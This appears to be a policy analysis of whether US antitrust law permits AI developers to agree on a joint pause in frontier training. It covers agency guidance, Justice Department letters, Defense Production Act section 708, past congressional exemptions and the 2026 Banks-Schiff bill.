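In a policy statement, the agencies tell companies how they intend to use their own powers. Courts need not follow it, although according to Mondaq it can carry persuasive weight in private and state cases.

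The 2014 statement on cyber threats reassured companies about exchanging technical details of an attack and ways to block it. That reassurance did not extend to exchanging information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans, which include a developer's training schedule.

The agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. These included a "safety zone", under which the agencies would normally leave joint projects alone if the companies involved had no more than 20% of each affected market between them. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. They thought the document relied on outdated policy and, according to ICLE, that its safe harbors had "no basis in federal antitrust statutes". FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, and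 Melissa Holyoak dissented. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

ICLE answers that the safety zones never changed the law and that the agencies used them only to tell companies where they would focus enforcement. This is a fair defence of the guidelines, but it also means they offered little protection against anyone other than the agencies.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. Comments closed in May, and the agencies had published no replacement by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. As of early December, they appear to have published neither draft nor final guidelines. The panel of former antitrust enforcers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) mostly wanted safe harbors or clearer rules on information sharing. One respondent wanted "bright lines to cite" when advising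 clients.

New guidelines might make joint safety work easier. ICLE asked for a safe harbor for joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25%, a two-year grace period for projects that outgrow that limit, and separate protection for companies that share cyber threat information. Felstead wants an explicit safe harbor for AI safety research. But the safety zone in the old guidelines excluded agreements that are illegal per se, and ICLE would keep that exclusion. The leading developers together also probably exceed 25% of the market. Even generous guidelines would therefore barely change the legal status of a joint pause.

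### Letters about a single plan

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan. They must describe the plan before starting it, and the department publishes its reply. The reply covers only the facts they disclosed, and the department can change its mind. But according to its regulations, it has never criminally prosecuted anyone over conduct that they had fully and truthfully disclosed in a request.

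An FTC advisory opinion works similarly. The commission can rescind one, but it will not pursue a company for what the company did in good faith while relying on the opinion.

The agencies can act quickly when they choose to. On 24 March 2020 they promised to answer Covid-19 requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Eleven days later the Justice Department cleared five medical distributors to work with federal officials on finding and delivering masks, gowns and medicines. In July it cleared six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments.

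Both letters had limits. The distributors had promised not to use their cooperation to raise prices or reduce output, and the drug companies would not exchange information on prices. The purpose of an AI pause, by contrast, is to reduce output for a while. To issue a similar letter for a pause, the department would have to announce that it did not intend to challenge conduct a court might hold illegal per se.

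A letter about joint testing of unreleased models is much more realistic. The companies could describe who would see the results and promise that each would make its own release decisions. Felstead suggests the department could invite such requests instead of waiting for them. The department does not seem to have published a letter on AI safety, and nobody has reported that a developer asked for one.

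### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to a real waiver. Under section 708, companies can make a voluntary agreement with the government's approval and then use it as a defence in antitrust cases. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The President, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
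2. Officials and companies draft the agreement. A federal official chairs the meetings, and the antitrust agencies receive notice of them.
3. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair and finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement, which lasts up to five years unless officials renew it.

The defence covers civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, so the companies could use it against a subscriber's lawsuit as well as a prosecution. They must show that they were carrying out the agreement, and they lose the defence if they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

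The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the pandemic. President Trump delegated the power in March 2020, and an agreement on medical supplies took effect in August. The first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, followed in December. The defence covered only what the participants did under the agreement and its plans.

Officials might be able to use section 708 for an AI pause, because the Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They could point to the attack on Hugging Face and argue that the next swarm of agents might disable a power grid. Section 708 also does not expressly exclude limits on production.

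But Congress passed the Act to help the government obtain supplies, and the agreements under it have mostly concerned goods such as ships and medical equipment. A plaintiff would argue that withholding a product does not help to provide for national defence. The Attorney General would also need to explain why milder measures would fail, which was a weak point in the pause by Alder, Birch and Cedar. The companies would also have to let officials attend their meetings, which the waiver Amodei wanted would not require.

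Section 708 still looks like the best option in existing law for developers who want to pause together, and it would stop private suits if it worked. The main obstacle is that the President would have to support a slowdown, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

### Exemptions that Congress has passed

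Congress has several times let competitors cooperate on a defined danger. Each exemption was narrower than the name of the problem might suggest.

| Act | What competitors could do | What it left outside its protection | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television violence, 1990 | Write joint voluntary guidelines | Boycotts | Three years |
| Year 2000 computer failures, 1998 | Share information and work together on repairs | Boycotts, market division, and agreements on prices or output | Until July 2001 |
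| Cybersecurity information, 2015 | Exchange threat information and help each other respond | Price fixing, market division, monopolisation and boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans | Ten years at first, then short renewals |

The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 is the closest of the three to an agreement on product quality. Senator Paul Simon wanted the networks to show less violence, but they were wary of agreeing on standards after the 1982 ruling against the broadcasters' advertising limits. The Act let them discuss violence and write guidelines together. ABC, CBS and NBC published joint standards in December 1992, a year before the exemption expired. Each network still decided what to broadcast, and the Act did not protect a joint refusal to buy from a producer of violent programs.

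The 1998 act dealt with old computers that stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail on 1 January 2000. Companies were afraid to discuss repairs with competitors. Congress faced a deadline and few opponents, and it passed the law only about three months after President Clinton proposed it. Under the act, two makers of hospital equipment could share a repair, but they could not agree to stop selling new equipment until the danger had passed, because the act excluded agreements on output.

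Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 twenty months after the agencies' statement on the same subject. The statement had apparently not been enough, although the act also protected companies from other kinds of lawsuit. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers some research that AI laboratories might share, but he thinks Congress should say so expressly. The act is also temporary, which can make its future uncertain. In February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

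None of the three would have covered a promise to stop training. Felstead has proposed amending the joint research statute to allow temporary limits on output, subject to review, if they demonstrably reduce a specific risk. A bill now in Congress takes a different approach.

### The bill that would permit a slowdown

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill would let companies warn each other about distillation, in which somebody trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Its supporters include Google, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and a staff member of the Heritage Foundation.

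The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. One covers exchanges of information and assistance about AI security risks. The other would let companies agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks, although the announcement does not mention slower training. The risks include models that help to build biological weapons, damage critical infrastructure or escape human control. The bill also covers AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, which was one of Amodei's main concerns in September.

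#### How it would work for Alder, Birch and Cedar

Before starting their six-month pause, the three laboratories would notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need his permission, and the bill sets no waiting period.

If a Birch subscriber sued, the laboratories would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Any other purpose could play only an insubstantial part. The laboratories would not have to show that the pause benefited competition or that six months was the shortest period that would work, so their chances would be much better than under the rule of reason.

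However, an email in which a Cedar executive looked forward to catching up with Alder could defeat the defence and leave all three companies liable for the $900 million in the earlier example. The exemption is also only a defence, so the subscriber could still sue and the companies might spend years proving their motives.

The exemption also may not cover every state antitrust law. The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws only to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. A state with a stricter law might argue that the exemption does not apply to that law.

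#### What the bill leaves open

The bill has weaknesses that its sponsors' summaries do not mention. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolisation as outside the exemption, but in the bill that list applies only to the exemption for sharing information. A company that used a pause to fix prices would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but a boycott is harder to rule out. The bill does not limit agreements to the participants' own models, so developers might claim protection for persuading cloud companies not to rent computing power to a rival that refused to pause.

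The bill also requires the government to withhold the companies' notice from the public, so subscribers might not learn that laboratories had agreed to delay a better model. It sets no maximum length for a pause and, unlike the acts of 1990 and 1998, has no expiry date. The 2015 act excluded customer lists and future competitive plans from its protection, but the bill does not. Companies could hardly agree on a pause without discussing their plans, but the lack of these exclusions also affects the information-sharing exemption.

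The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase AI security risks overall. A pause might increase them if a slowdown in California let a Chinese developer take the lead with a more dangerous model. An administration that disliked pacing could use the provision to challenge almost any agreement, though it would have to persuade a judge.

An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the agencies more control. The Republican Bob Latta drafted it for the defence bill in June. It would have required notice to the FTC as well, and would have let either agency remove the protection if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. Companies would have found it hard to rely on an exemption that officials could cancel this way. The July bill dropped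 both provisions, which makes it more useful to developers but gives people who distrust them more reason to worry.

#### Progress in Congress

Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Latta introduced a House version of the Banks-Schiff bill on 23 July with eight cosponsors from both parties. It went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in late November, mostly over exports of AI chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed any of these measures by early December.

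### Laws that order a slowdown

A government order to stop avoids the Section 1 problem. It also binds companies that would rather continue, whereas an exemption helps only those that want to stop.

In June 2026 the executive branch imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Officials can stop a release very quickly, but they can also reverse themselves within weeks, which would make it hard for a laboratory to plan a year of safety work around such an order.

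Several bills would give the government clearer powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.
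- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.
- The Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce, would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until a set of federal safeguards was in place.

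The first two are for emergencies. An official could use them after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they would not easily support the extra year or two that Amodei wants, because a danger two years away is not imminent. The other two would impose a general slowdown and leave less to the companies' judgment, so a badly chosen definition could stop harmless research or miss a dangerous model until Congress amended it.

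### The dispute of autumn 2026

The companies' positions differed. Law360 reported a request for a broad exemption, while Amodei asked for a narrow one and OpenAI planned to start without either.

In September, FTC chair Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning the protection of established companies from newcomers. Safety rules cost a start-up a much larger share of its revenue than they cost a large laboratory, and an exemption might then let the large laboratories agree not to race each other. Some smaller technology companies and lawmakers share this concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

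The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward offered to meet the laboratories, referred to the 2014 cyber statement and was reportedly considering new guidance. But he too suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work. Semafor reported that his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" as long as the department could still stop unlawful collaboration.

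Officials from the Biden administration reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. Gail Slater, who ran the antitrust division before Assefi, apparently disagrees. She is presumably the "Gale Slater" of the think tank American Compass quoted in the sponsors' announcement of the Banks-Schiff bill. She called the bill's exemption well crafted, but spoke only of information sharing and defence against foreign adversaries.

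In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most of the published answers opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. The answers were anonymous and the Chamber did not say how many people took part, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how opinion was divided.

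#### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law is probably enough for most joint safety work, and Miller is right that the companies have several ways to get more certainty about it, but the argument fails for a joint pause.

Kanter replies that companies don't need a joint pause because each can make its own product safe. This is true of a faulty chatbot, but it is less convincing where a careful company would lose its customers to a careless one. Liability could change those incentives. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed letting victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible, which would make carelessness more expensive for every developer without requiring an agreement among them. But victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

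#### Whether guidance is enough

Guidance works best where the law is already favourable but companies are nervous. For example, it could reassure Google that sending Anthropic a jailbreak is lawful. If the agencies used guidance to approve pauses, it would not bind the subscribers in *Buist*.

One of the Chamber's experts also objected that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against public safety, especially after *Professional Engineers*. The same expert preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. But this means a company planning a two-year slowdown could lose the guidance it relied on partway through. The agencies withdrew the guidelines of 2000 after 24 years, without notice or a transition period.

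#### Whether only Congress can stop private and state suits

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might already give AI developers the legal protection they need to coordinate. Developers who say they need a new law should explain why they have not asked for an agreement under this one. The likely reason is that the administration would refuse, though the companies may also prefer not to negotiate in front of officials.

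A new exemption might not end the lawsuits either. Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and the Banks-Schiff bill would leave companies to prove their motives at trial. A statute that required advance approval and then barred suits over the approved conduct would give companies much more certainty, but it would take longer to use.

#### Whether an exemption would shelter a cartel

The danger is real because developers also have commercial reasons to slow down together. But the evidence does not establish that the request for an exemption is a ruse. Anthropic delayed its own training without an exemption, though it was also the company best placed to benefit from one.

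A loose exemption would be risky even if the companies' motives were honest, since a later chief executive might use it differently. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting agreements to the participants' own models, requiring the notices to be published without security details, and requiring officials to approve and renew each pause. These terms would weaken Ferguson's objection, because the companies could not exclude a newcomer or extend the pause by themselves. Some developers might find the terms too slow or intrusive, but they would be milder than those of section 708 in one respect, since nobody would have to find a threat to national defence.

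#### The next Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need the support of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans already support the Banks-Schiff bill, but as a defence against China rather than as a way to slow AI development. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.
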